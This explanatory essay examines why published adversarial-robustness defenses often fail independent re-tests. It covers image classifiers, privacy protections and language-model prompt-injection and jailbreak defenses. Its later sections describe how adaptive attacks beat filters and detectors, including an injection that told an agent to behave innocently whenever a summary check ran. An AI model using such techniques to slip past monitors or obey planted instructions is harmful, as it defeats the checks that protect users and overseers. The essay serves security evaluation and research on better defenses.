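IEEE S&P had accepted a similar paper on AI-Guardian in 2023. One of its graphs showed attacks succeeding about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 is already enough to replace any image with any other. The paper also reported that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time, although almost all the digits in the images lie entirely within that area. Its authors have since acknowledged that Carlini's attack works.

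Two papers are too few to show how often reviewers miss errors like these. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) lists technical soundness among the things that reviewers can only partly check, since deep errors may come to light much later. That is a weak excuse here, because the errors in these two papers were not deep and a reviewer could have found them without running any code.

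### How reviewing can fill the record with unsound defenses

A small calculation shows what happens if reviewers can't tell good defenses from bad ones. The numbers are invented except for 75, the midpoint of Carlini's range for the number of defenses submitted to one conference.

Suppose that 3 of the 75 are sound. Reviewers accept 30% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. On average they accept 0.9 sound papers and 14.4 unsound ones, so the sound share of accepted defenses is

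$$\frac{3 \times 0.30}{3 \times 0.30 + 72 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.9}{15.3} \approx 6\%$$

Changing the two acceptance rates gives these results:

| Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Sound share of accepted defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 30% | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 40% |

Because unsound papers are so much more common in this example, rejecting more of them helps more than accepting more of the sound ones. Even with both improvements, most accepted defenses are still unsound. Reviewing can also lower the share of sound papers. If reviewers prefer bold claims and accept only 10% of the sound papers while still accepting 20% of the unsound ones, 2% of accepted papers are sound, compared with 4% of submissions.

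Authors can also resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Suppose they submit each paper to as many as four conferences until one accepts it, and each conference decides independently. An unsound paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each conference then has a 59% chance of being published. If every conference cuts its acceptance rate for unsound papers to 5%, that chance is still 19%, and about 15% of published defenses are sound, instead of the 20% in the table.

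The 3 is the least certain number. If 15 of the 75 submissions were sound, the original acceptance rates would give a sound share of 27%. Nobody knows the real figure because outsiders have seriously tested few defenses.

### Results that never appear

Several kinds of evidence that would help are missing from the literature altogether:

- **Failed attacks.** Someone who attacks a defense for a month and gets nowhere has learned something useful to anyone thinking of adopting it, but has no attack to publish. A defense that has survived five serious attempts can look exactly like one that nobody has tried to break.
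- **Defenses that their own authors broke.** These disappear before publication, so other people may spend months on the same idea. Carlini says that he has also broken a dozen or so unpublished defenses.
- **Single breaks.** If a researcher breaks one defense and doesn't write it up, the defense keeps its good name. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar case outside security, in which a researcher found that a new training method had looked good only against a badly tuned rival. He said so on Twitter and never published it, because he thought that the field would not value the correction.
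- **Companies' private defenses.** Firms have good reason to protect their models and little reason to explain how. Zhang cites a survey of model theft whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat, which is not evidence that there are none.

The first and last of these omissions make defenses look scarcer or less tested than they are, while the other two make them look more successful. Counting published papers can't show which effect is larger.

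### Attempts to change reviewing

Carlini proposes that conferences accept defenses that make a small claim and support it well. In the calculation above, this would raise the acceptance rate for sound papers but not lower it for unsound ones. Zhang leaves open which incentives would bring more defense research.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a more concrete proposal in a 2025 NeurIPS position paper. They want machine learning conferences to create a separate track for refutations and critiques. Conferences generally can't correct a paper after accepting it or force its authors to withdraw it, and reviewers who don't care about the original paper tend not to care about its refutation. In the new track, reviewers would apply standards written for critiques, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link each critique to the paper it criticizes.

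One objection to a special track for refutations is that conferences already accept important ones in their main programs. Another is that the track would attract nitpicking and feuds. Refutations can also be wrong. One paper first reported that a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, but its authors then found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. I think this is an argument for the track, since critics who post their attacks online may have no reviewers.

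The closest any of these conferences has come is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which NeurIPS describes as an experiment. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment, will become an official part of the conference, and that careful failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as confirmations. But according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first be accepted by the journal TMLR and must concern work published in leading machine learning venues in 2025 or later. Accepted studies will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

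Reproducing a result is also different from refuting it. Someone who ran Sabre's first public code unchanged would probably have confirmed its high accuracy, because the code included the weak attack. The new track does invite papers that test the limits of a published claim, so a new attack on a recent defense might qualify. An attack on Sabre would not, because Sabre is too old and appeared at a security conference.

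Wang and colleagues propose a more general change, in which someone independent would check each influential review before it could affect the decision. That might stop a confident but uninformed reviewer from getting a bad defense accepted, if the checker knew how to test defenses.

Recent changes at security conferences both encourage and discourage re-testing defenses. For its 2026 conference, USENIX made acceptance conditional on authors sharing their code and other materials or explaining why they could not. This should make defenses easier to re-test. Carlini, for example, could trace Sabre's failure to a single line because its code was public. But the USENIX call for papers for the 2027 conference lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes (USENIX, 2026). IEEE S&P, which accepted both Sabre and AI-Guardian, only "strongly encouraged" authors to share their materials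 in 2026.

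## Re-tests of defenses for image classifiers and private training data

Researchers gain little by re-testing other people's defenses, but a few have done it on a large scale. The best known examples are five studies of image classifiers published between 2017 and 2022. These studies are now dated, but because of them, the field expects researchers to attack their own defense with full knowledge of how it works.

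### Detectors that had faced only weak attacks

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose this approach.

Carlini and Wagner first assumed an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, but they used a stronger attack than the original papers had. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed. One of these was a second neural network that examines the classifier's internal layers. It caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

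They then assumed an attacker who knows how the detector works, and wrote loss functions for finding images that fool both the classifier and the detector. These attacks defeated all ten detectors, five of which did not make adversarial examples any harder to produce.

The most effective of the ten detectors runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejects an image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack designed for it. Carlini and Wagner found that their loss was hard to optimize, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. Someone who stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly good defense. The attack still had to change small color photographs about five times as much as before, though the changes remained invisible, and Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one they did not completely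 break.

Another detector worked on MNIST's handwritten digits only because their border pixels are almost always black and standard attacks happened to lighten them slightly. This difference does not exist in color photographs, and an attacker can easily avoid creating it.

Seven of the ten detectors still had no public code after Carlini and Wagner asked for it, so the two rebuilt those detectors themselves. They thank four of the designers for discussing the work but do not say whether any of them accepted the results.

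### How gradient masking works

A classifier that reads a single pixel is enough to show how a defense can hide adversarial examples without removing them. Let $x$ be the pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1. The defense rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth, and the classifier then computes a score:

$$s = 10\,(\mathrm{round}(x) - 0.55)$$

The classifier outputs "dark" if $s$ is negative and "light" otherwise. A pixel with brightness 0.52 has the correct label "dark". The attacker may change the brightness by up to 0.05, to anything from 0.47 to 0.57, and wants to raise $s$ above zero.

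The original pixel, $x = 0.52$, rounds to 0.5, so $s$ is −0.5. To find the gradient, the attacker checks how $s$ responds to a tiny change in $x$. A brightness of 0.521 also rounds to 0.5, so $s$ stays at −0.5 and the gradient is exactly zero. The usual attack moves $x$ by the step size times the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so $x$ is still 0.52 after a thousand steps and the tester records a failed attack.

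Yet a brightness of 0.56 is within the limit. It rounds to 0.6, which makes $s$ equal to 0.5 and the answer "light". The rounding deprives the attacker of the gradient but does not change the answer for any pixel. With or without rounding, the classifier answers "light" from 0.55 upwards and "dark" below that.

The chain rule of calculus shows where it went:

$$\frac{ds}{dx} = 10 \times \frac{d\,\mathrm{round}(x)}{dx} = 10 \times 0 = 0$$

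Rounding barely changes $x$, so the attacker can treat it as leaving $x$ unchanged, but only while computing the gradient. The last factor then becomes 1 instead of 0, and the gradient becomes 10, which is positive, so the attacker increases $x$. With a step size of 0.02, $x$ goes from 0.52 to 0.54 to 0.56, and the real classifier, rounding included, outputs "light". Because the attacker always checks the result on the full defense, a poor approximation may waste time but can't make a failed attack look successful.

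*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method for attacking defenses in general. For the gradient calculation only, the attacker replaces any step that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the search often takes more steps. Six years later, the same method defeated one of the repaired versions of Sabre.

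Defenses can also mask gradients with randomness. If a defense resizes each image at random, the gradient from one run may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs. Other defenses put the image through such a long series of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. Here too, the attacker can often replace that series with a simpler function.

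### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen defense papers at ICLR 2018 and attacked the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Of these, they broke six completely and one partially, always within the threat model that the original authors had chosen. For four of them, the original and new figures are:

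| Defense | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a similar but more probable one | 46% | 9% |
| Encoding brightness as ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The 30% in the last row is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. The model was trained on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

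Athalye and colleagues partly broke one defense, which uses an image generator to redraw each handwritten digit before classifying it. Their attack succeeded 45% of the time. They showed that the generator can produce adversarial examples, so a version that redrew every image perfectly would give no protection. The real version did better because its redrawing was imperfect, which sometimes spoiled the attack.

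Both defenses that did not rely on gradient masking were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for them. One claim was a modest 16% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by only a fairly small amount.

Some of the original papers contained signs that their defenses were weaker than reported. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, but adversarial examples copied from a different model cut the brightness encoding's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. The paper on random resizing dismissed an attack that averages over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Such an attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

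Athalye and colleagues report some replies from the original authors, mostly about what the defenses were for. One team said its defense might be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it rebuilds images. Another said its method of telling adversarial examples from ordinary images was never intended as a defense.

### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

Authors increasingly tested their own defenses with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none of the defenses re-tested in 2017 had been tested this way, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these attacks were any good, they re-tested thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and published the results for all of them. All thirteen were much weaker than their authors had claimed, and breaking them took no new techniques.

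Sometimes the original attack had stopped too early. One defense combines several models trained to give varied outputs. In its original evaluation, it kept 48% accuracy under attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered it to 0%.

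Another team had designed its model to have no useful gradient, and reported 50% accuracy when it added adversarial training. The model's scores jumped with very small changes to an image, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

The most careful paper used a separate detector for each category, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected its defense to survive. An attacker only has to fool the detector for the category that the classifier has chosen, but the paper's own attack also spent effort on the others. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one category at a time, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% for another. The paper had overstated both figures, but 37% is still useful, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack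 would lower it much.

They contacted all thirteen teams before publishing. Twelve confirmed the results, and one never replied.

### A standard test and its gaps

Few authors have the skill or patience to tailor attacks to a defense by hand. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a test that requires neither. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misread if any attack succeeds. Two follow the gradient, halving their step size when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth makes random changes without using gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

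The two gradient attacks differ in their loss function. The standard loss depends on how large the classifier's scores are. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the answers, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer stores it as zero. Croce and Hein's alternative avoids this by dividing one difference in scores by another:

$$L = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

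Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct category, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so $L$ stays the same. One defended model kept 80% accuracy under the attack with the standard loss, but 41% under a version with the new loss.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers at leading conferences. Some models were public, and other authors sent theirs on request, but several did not reply or had no model or code to share. For the 49 models without a random component, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported in every case but one, where the figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models,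 and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those.

The main results table lists 46 of these models, and 24 of them had a measured accuracy within four points of the published one. The typical published figure was therefore a little too high, and a minority were badly wrong, which is a milder result than thirteen breaks out of thirteen. Most of the strongest models used variants of adversarial training.

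AutoAttack became the basis of a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). A standard test makes results comparable, but someone can still design a defense that happens to defeat AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and Hein themselves call it a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues note that it had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they examined, and that it only partly succeeded against two of these, which their own attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors.

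RobustBench excludes defenses that run an optimization for each new input, because these can disrupt standard attacks. Such a defense might take forty steps to clean up an image, or adjust the model itself, before classifying the image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, chose nine recent examples to represent the range of designs and designed attacks for them. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and how many times longer each defense takes to run than the model it is built on.

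| Where the defense appeared | Original paper | Re-test | Same model without the defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| ICLR 2021 (smaller pixel limit) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Preprint, 2021 | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AAAI 2022 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| ICLR 2020 | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Preprint, 2021 | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
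| ICML 2021 workshop | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| ICCV 2021 | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ICML 2021 | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Several figures in the re-test column look less respectable when compared with the next column. Four of the defenses made an already robust model slightly weaker. The defense in the last row protected a model with no robustness of its own, but it was 176 times slower and still did worse than good adversarially trained models.

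The original evaluation behind the first row mistakenly counted unaltered images as attacks. It ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and tested the resulting images on the defended one. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image. The underlying model resisted more than half of the attacks, so most of the test images were unaltered photographs, and the defense was credited with classifying them correctly.

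### Privacy defenses and the people an average hides

Re-tests of privacy defenses have found similar mistakes and a measurement problem. Researchers usually test these defenses with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whose data was used in training, and they have often reported the attacker's average success.

Suppose that a hospital's test covers 1,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. For 990 of them the attacker can do no better than toss a coin. The other ten have unusual records, and the attacker is always right about them. The attacker's expected accuracy is

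$$\frac{990 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 1}{1000} = 50.5\%$$

The defense looks nearly perfect, even though it completely fails to protect ten of the 1,000 people. An attacker who can tell which guesses are reliable will use those ten and ignore the other 990.

One remedy, which *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) credits to Carlini and colleagues, is to count how many members an attacker can identify while almost never mistaking a non-member for a member. In the example, the attacker can identify about five of the 500 members, or 1%, without any such mistakes. This shows that some people are exposed, but 1% still sounds small, and the figure doesn't measure how severely those people are exposed. Testers can address this by measuring the leak separately for the most vulnerable records.

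*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested several defenses that offer no mathematical guarantee. The original evaluations relied on averages, and they often used outdated attacks or failed to adapt them to unusual features of the defense. The defenses leaked much more than reported, by a factor of ten or more according to the *Forgotten-by-Design* summary, and their ranking changed completely. A well-tuned version of differentially private training protected privacy better than any of them while leaving the model about equally useful, even with settings that give it only a weak formal guarantee.

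A more recent case involves model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs images resembling the training data. The original tests of NegLS, a defense against model inversion, varied the attack's loss function, learning rate (a kind of step size) and starting point. They included a higher learning rate and a particular loss function, but never both together. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) combined the two and found that NegLS was more vulnerable than originally reported.

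Defenses against poisoning and backdoors may have the same weakness. Abad and colleagues found that researchers who propose backdoor defenses almost never test them against adaptive attacks, so the published results resemble those for image detectors before 2017.

### Re-tests since 2025

The pattern appears to continue for image defenses, although the recent evidence is narrower than the earlier studies. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports adaptive attacks that get past leading defenses against black-box attackers who watch a classifier's scores. These defenses, which include AAA (2022), alter the scores without changing the final answer. Like the rounding in the one-pixel example, this leaves every adversarial example in place and at best makes them harder to find. That can still help if each query costs the attacker money or risks detection. The paper also proposes a replacement, which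 created an incentive to show that the older defenses fail, and outsiders will need to test the new one.

The AI agents that attacked the defenses in *AutoAdvExBench* in effect carried out a large automated re-test, but those defenses come from ten years of papers, so the results don't show whether the newest ones are any better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the subject and describes a "persistent cycle" of proposals and breaks. It finds no defense for current image-and-text systems that is robust in practice, backed by proof and able to work at scale. Its examples of large re-tests date from 2017, 2018 and 2020, so it is better evidence that the problem remains unsolved than that recent defenses fail as often as older ones did.

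### What the break rates can show

Thirteen breaks out of thirteen would not show that every published defense is unsound, even if the thirteen were a random sample. If a tenth of all published defenses were sound, a random sample of thirteen would include none of them about a quarter of the time, since $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$. If a fifth were sound, it would include none about 5% of the time.

The thirteen defenses were also not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to teach people how to attack defenses, so they looked for variety and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one they already had. They chose one defense partly because its design contradicted the lessons of earlier work on gradient masking, and they suspected from the start that another would be easy to break. But they also included some they thought were strong, and they did not drop any after seeing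 the results.

Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers to appear, and Athalye and colleagues took every paper at one conference that met their conditions. Both groups had less freedom to choose easy targets, so their results are better evidence about the defenses of their time. Croce and Hein's sample was the broadest, but it left out authors who supplied nothing, whose defenses may well have been worse than average. Together, these studies suggest that new kinds of defense usually failed, while variants of adversarial training usually lost a few points. The number of defenses counted as failing therefore depends on how many of each kind are in the sample.

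A small group did most of this work. Only twelve people wrote the five image studies. Carlini was an author of three, and Croce and Hein of two. Any blind spot they share will affect all of their studies. One of the twelve, Aleksander Mądry, helped to develop the form of adversarial training that survived in 2018, and coauthored the 2020 study that broke thirteen other defenses. This is less worrying because Croce and Hein tested his defense, and measured 44% where the original paper had reported 47%. A successful attack is also easy for others to check, and twelve of the thirteen teams in 2020 agreed that their own defenses had failed. The group's judgment matters more when an attack fails, because readers then have to trust that the attackers tried hard enough.

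None of these studies measured harm. Most assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and can change every pixel slightly, and they tested many of the defenses on tiny images. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe any deployed system relied on the thirteen defenses they broke, and they did not claim that the ideas behind those defenses were worthless. One of the defenses trains a classifier on images with many pixels missing. When they attacked that classifier by itself, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never seen an adversarial example in training.

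## Re-tests of defenses for language models

By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed an image defense had tried an adaptive attack on it. Researchers who moved on to language models mostly stopped doing this. They tested defenses on static test sets, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. Their re-test of twelve defenses, which USENIX Security published in 2026, is the closest equivalent to the image studies. Two of its fourteen authors, Carlini and Tramèr, also wrote the 2020 study of thirteen image defenses.

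### The twelve defenses

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. RPO adds a gradient-tuned passage meant to stop jailbreaks.

Another three defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do it for prompt injection. Four more (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe.

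The last two defenses depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the planted text.

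### The attacks and their results

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. All four work by proposing candidate texts, scoring them, and using the best to propose more. The first uses gradients, and they tried it only on RPO. In the second, a language model gets five tries at a task, receives the reply and a score after each, and repeats this over 32 sessions. Training then adjusts its weights toward whatever scored well. The third is the automated search that defeated Meta-SecAlign, with up to 800 queries per task. The fourth is a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. None of the basic ideas was new, and for each defense they chose the methods they expected to work best.

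The table covers the eight defenses tested on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. Meta-SecAlign is itself a model, and the other rows show results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% as published, 5% in the re-test | 96% | 73% |
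| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other four did no better. The trained attacker succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it beat StruQ in every case. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defense missed almost no attacks, but it missed all of the trained attacker's, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

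Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the user's request required, so they did not look malicious. Repeating the request doesn't help if the model treats the action as part of it, and a filter that blocks such text will also block ordinary office messages. Against StruQ, the attacker imitated messages from the system. The attacker defeated MELON with instructions that told the agent to behave innocently whenever someone asked for a summary. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

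PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Part of its resistance may come from blocking too much.

The results were less one-sided with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks with no defense, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Over 80 tasks, Spotlighting prevented about 22 successful attacks without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would close the gap, but did not test one. Their general statement that prompt-based defenses add no robustness does not fit the results for this model.

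### People against the automated search

People and the search attacked the same defended systems in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the search. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of success in a scenario, there would still be about a 99% chance that at least one would succeed.

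The search ran once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two people.

The contest also compared the success rate of submissions with and without each defense. MELON cut the rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, so contestants needed far more attempts. With Spotlighting, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, more likely because people with different skills attacked the defended and undefended versions than because Spotlighting made the model easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues write that contestants beat every challenge, but their tables list a rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter and for another version of Gemini behind MELON. A few successes may have been rounded down to zero.

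### How far these results reach

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that many real attackers lack. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The attackers also had large budgets, but this mattered less than it sounds because the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries in the table's rows. The highest median for any combination was 110, for MELON with GPT-5 Mini.

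The success rates for different defenses are not all comparable, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test where they could. They also chose the defenses for variety, so breaking all twelve does not show what share of the field's defenses would break. They left out defenses that lock in an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because that design would have made the attacks fail on most of the chosen tasks.

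Chen and colleagues concede that strong adaptive attacks still beat Meta-SecAlign. They now cite the search attack and point to newer work that trains models against stronger attacks. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the automated search, is also one of StruQ's four authors.

### Why static test sets mislead

None of the fixed attacks in this re-test succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. Anyone could therefore put a filter that did nothing in front of the model and report a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search, however, succeeded on three-quarters of the tasks. A static test set consists of attacks that worked on some earlier system, and developers have had time to train newer models against them.

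Attacks also tend to work best on the model they were written for. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) saved 62 successful series of attacks and replayed each one three times against three commercial models. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original target and 12% against the other two. A list of attacks collected from one model is therefore a weak test of another, even when both are about equally vulnerable.

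The main experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. Language models attacked each other in 21 scenarios of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker saw every reply, while the defender started afresh each round. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round. After 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier version of the paper, presented at ICML 2026, gave slightly higher figures of 8.3% to 19.0%.

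Extra attempts alone do not explain the rise. In three of the scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none. The format does favor the attacker by letting only the attacker remember earlier rounds. In a similar test, a defender with memory of earlier rounds lost 31.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for one without it.

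The contents of a static test set can matter as much as its age. Jain and colleagues tested a defense consisting of one paragraph that tells the model to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. In two scenarios where the attacker forged someone's authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 to none. In a scenario where the attacker sought a password, they stayed at 18 in 45. The defense would have scored perfectly on a test set containing only the forged-authority attacks.

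Designers can make the problem worse by training a defense on the same kinds of attack they later use to test it. Chen and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign on simple injections placed at the beginning or end of a document. Training on fixed attacks also failed for image models, and the adversarial training that survived re-tests generated new attacks against the model throughout training.

### No standard attack for language models

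Someone who proposes an image defense can run AutoAttack to get a reasonable first estimate of its robustness. No comparable tool exists for language models, so careful authors have to build an attack themselves.

Gradients let attackers fool image models with little computation, but they may help less against language models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG, which uses gradients, with TAP, in which a language model writes attacks and revises the most promising ones. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 24% of the time and TAP 45%. The researchers then replaced GCG's gradient with random choices. On the tasks used for this check, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the original about 25%, so the gradient gave no measurable help.

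TAP needs no gradients, but its results depend on which model writes the attacks. Hofer and colleagues looked for injections that would work across many tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, these succeeded 45% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them and 11% when the weaker GPT-5 Mini did. Some models refused to write attacks because of their safety training, and a few produced injections that included warnings not to trust them. A defense can therefore look strong because the model writing the attacks was weak or refused to help. Many testers also use automated judges to decide whether an attack worked, and these judges make errors too.

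Researchers testing a defense can't easily reuse someone else's stronger attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that most researchers withhold their attack code or attacker models for fear of misuse. The team found only one reproducible adaptive attack, which succeeded on 2 of 80 AgentDojo tasks against a Gemini model with its product defenses switched on. The team's own attack succeeded on 6 of the 80 tasks within 25 queries.

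### Other re-tests of prompt injection defenses

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight prompt injection defenses, with success rates above 50% against each, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, published seven months before the paper by Nasr and colleagues. They used 100 test cases and had white-box access to two small models. For filters, they searched for text that would fool both the filter and the agent, as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors in 2017. The Protect AI detector, which Nasr and colleagues later beat by other means, caught 61% of the original injections but only 1% or 10% of the adapted ones, depending on the agent.

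Zhan and colleagues did not run their adaptive attacks on undefended agents, so their results can't show whether the defenses made attacks any harder. The results do refute any claim that these defenses stop a determined attacker.

In later re-tests, adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than fixed ones, but the size of the increase differed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues found. A measured success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, so the lower figures don't cast doubt on the higher ones. The paper also proposes a new defense.

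*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to try to make a model reveal secrets in nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself failed. The only defense that worked was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets that the developer can specify in advance, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a harmful email.

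### Unlearning and open-weight models

Some developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested an unlearning method called RMU with 43 questions on biology that could be misused. Experienced human attackers with no technical background in biosecurity recovered answers to 51.2% of them over 240 hours. Six automated attacks together recovered 25.6%, and the best single one recovered 11.6%. Human skill alone does not explain the difference, because the human attackers could hold a long conversation with the model, while the automated attacks each had one message.

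Li and colleagues found larger gaps for jailbreak defenses. Cygnet's designers had reported that no automated attack worked, but people succeeded on 70.4% of harmful requests. Cygnet had looked stronger than a related defense called RR in automated tests, but people broke RR less often, on 51.7% of requests. Automated tests can therefore make defenses look stronger than they are and rank them in the wrong order.

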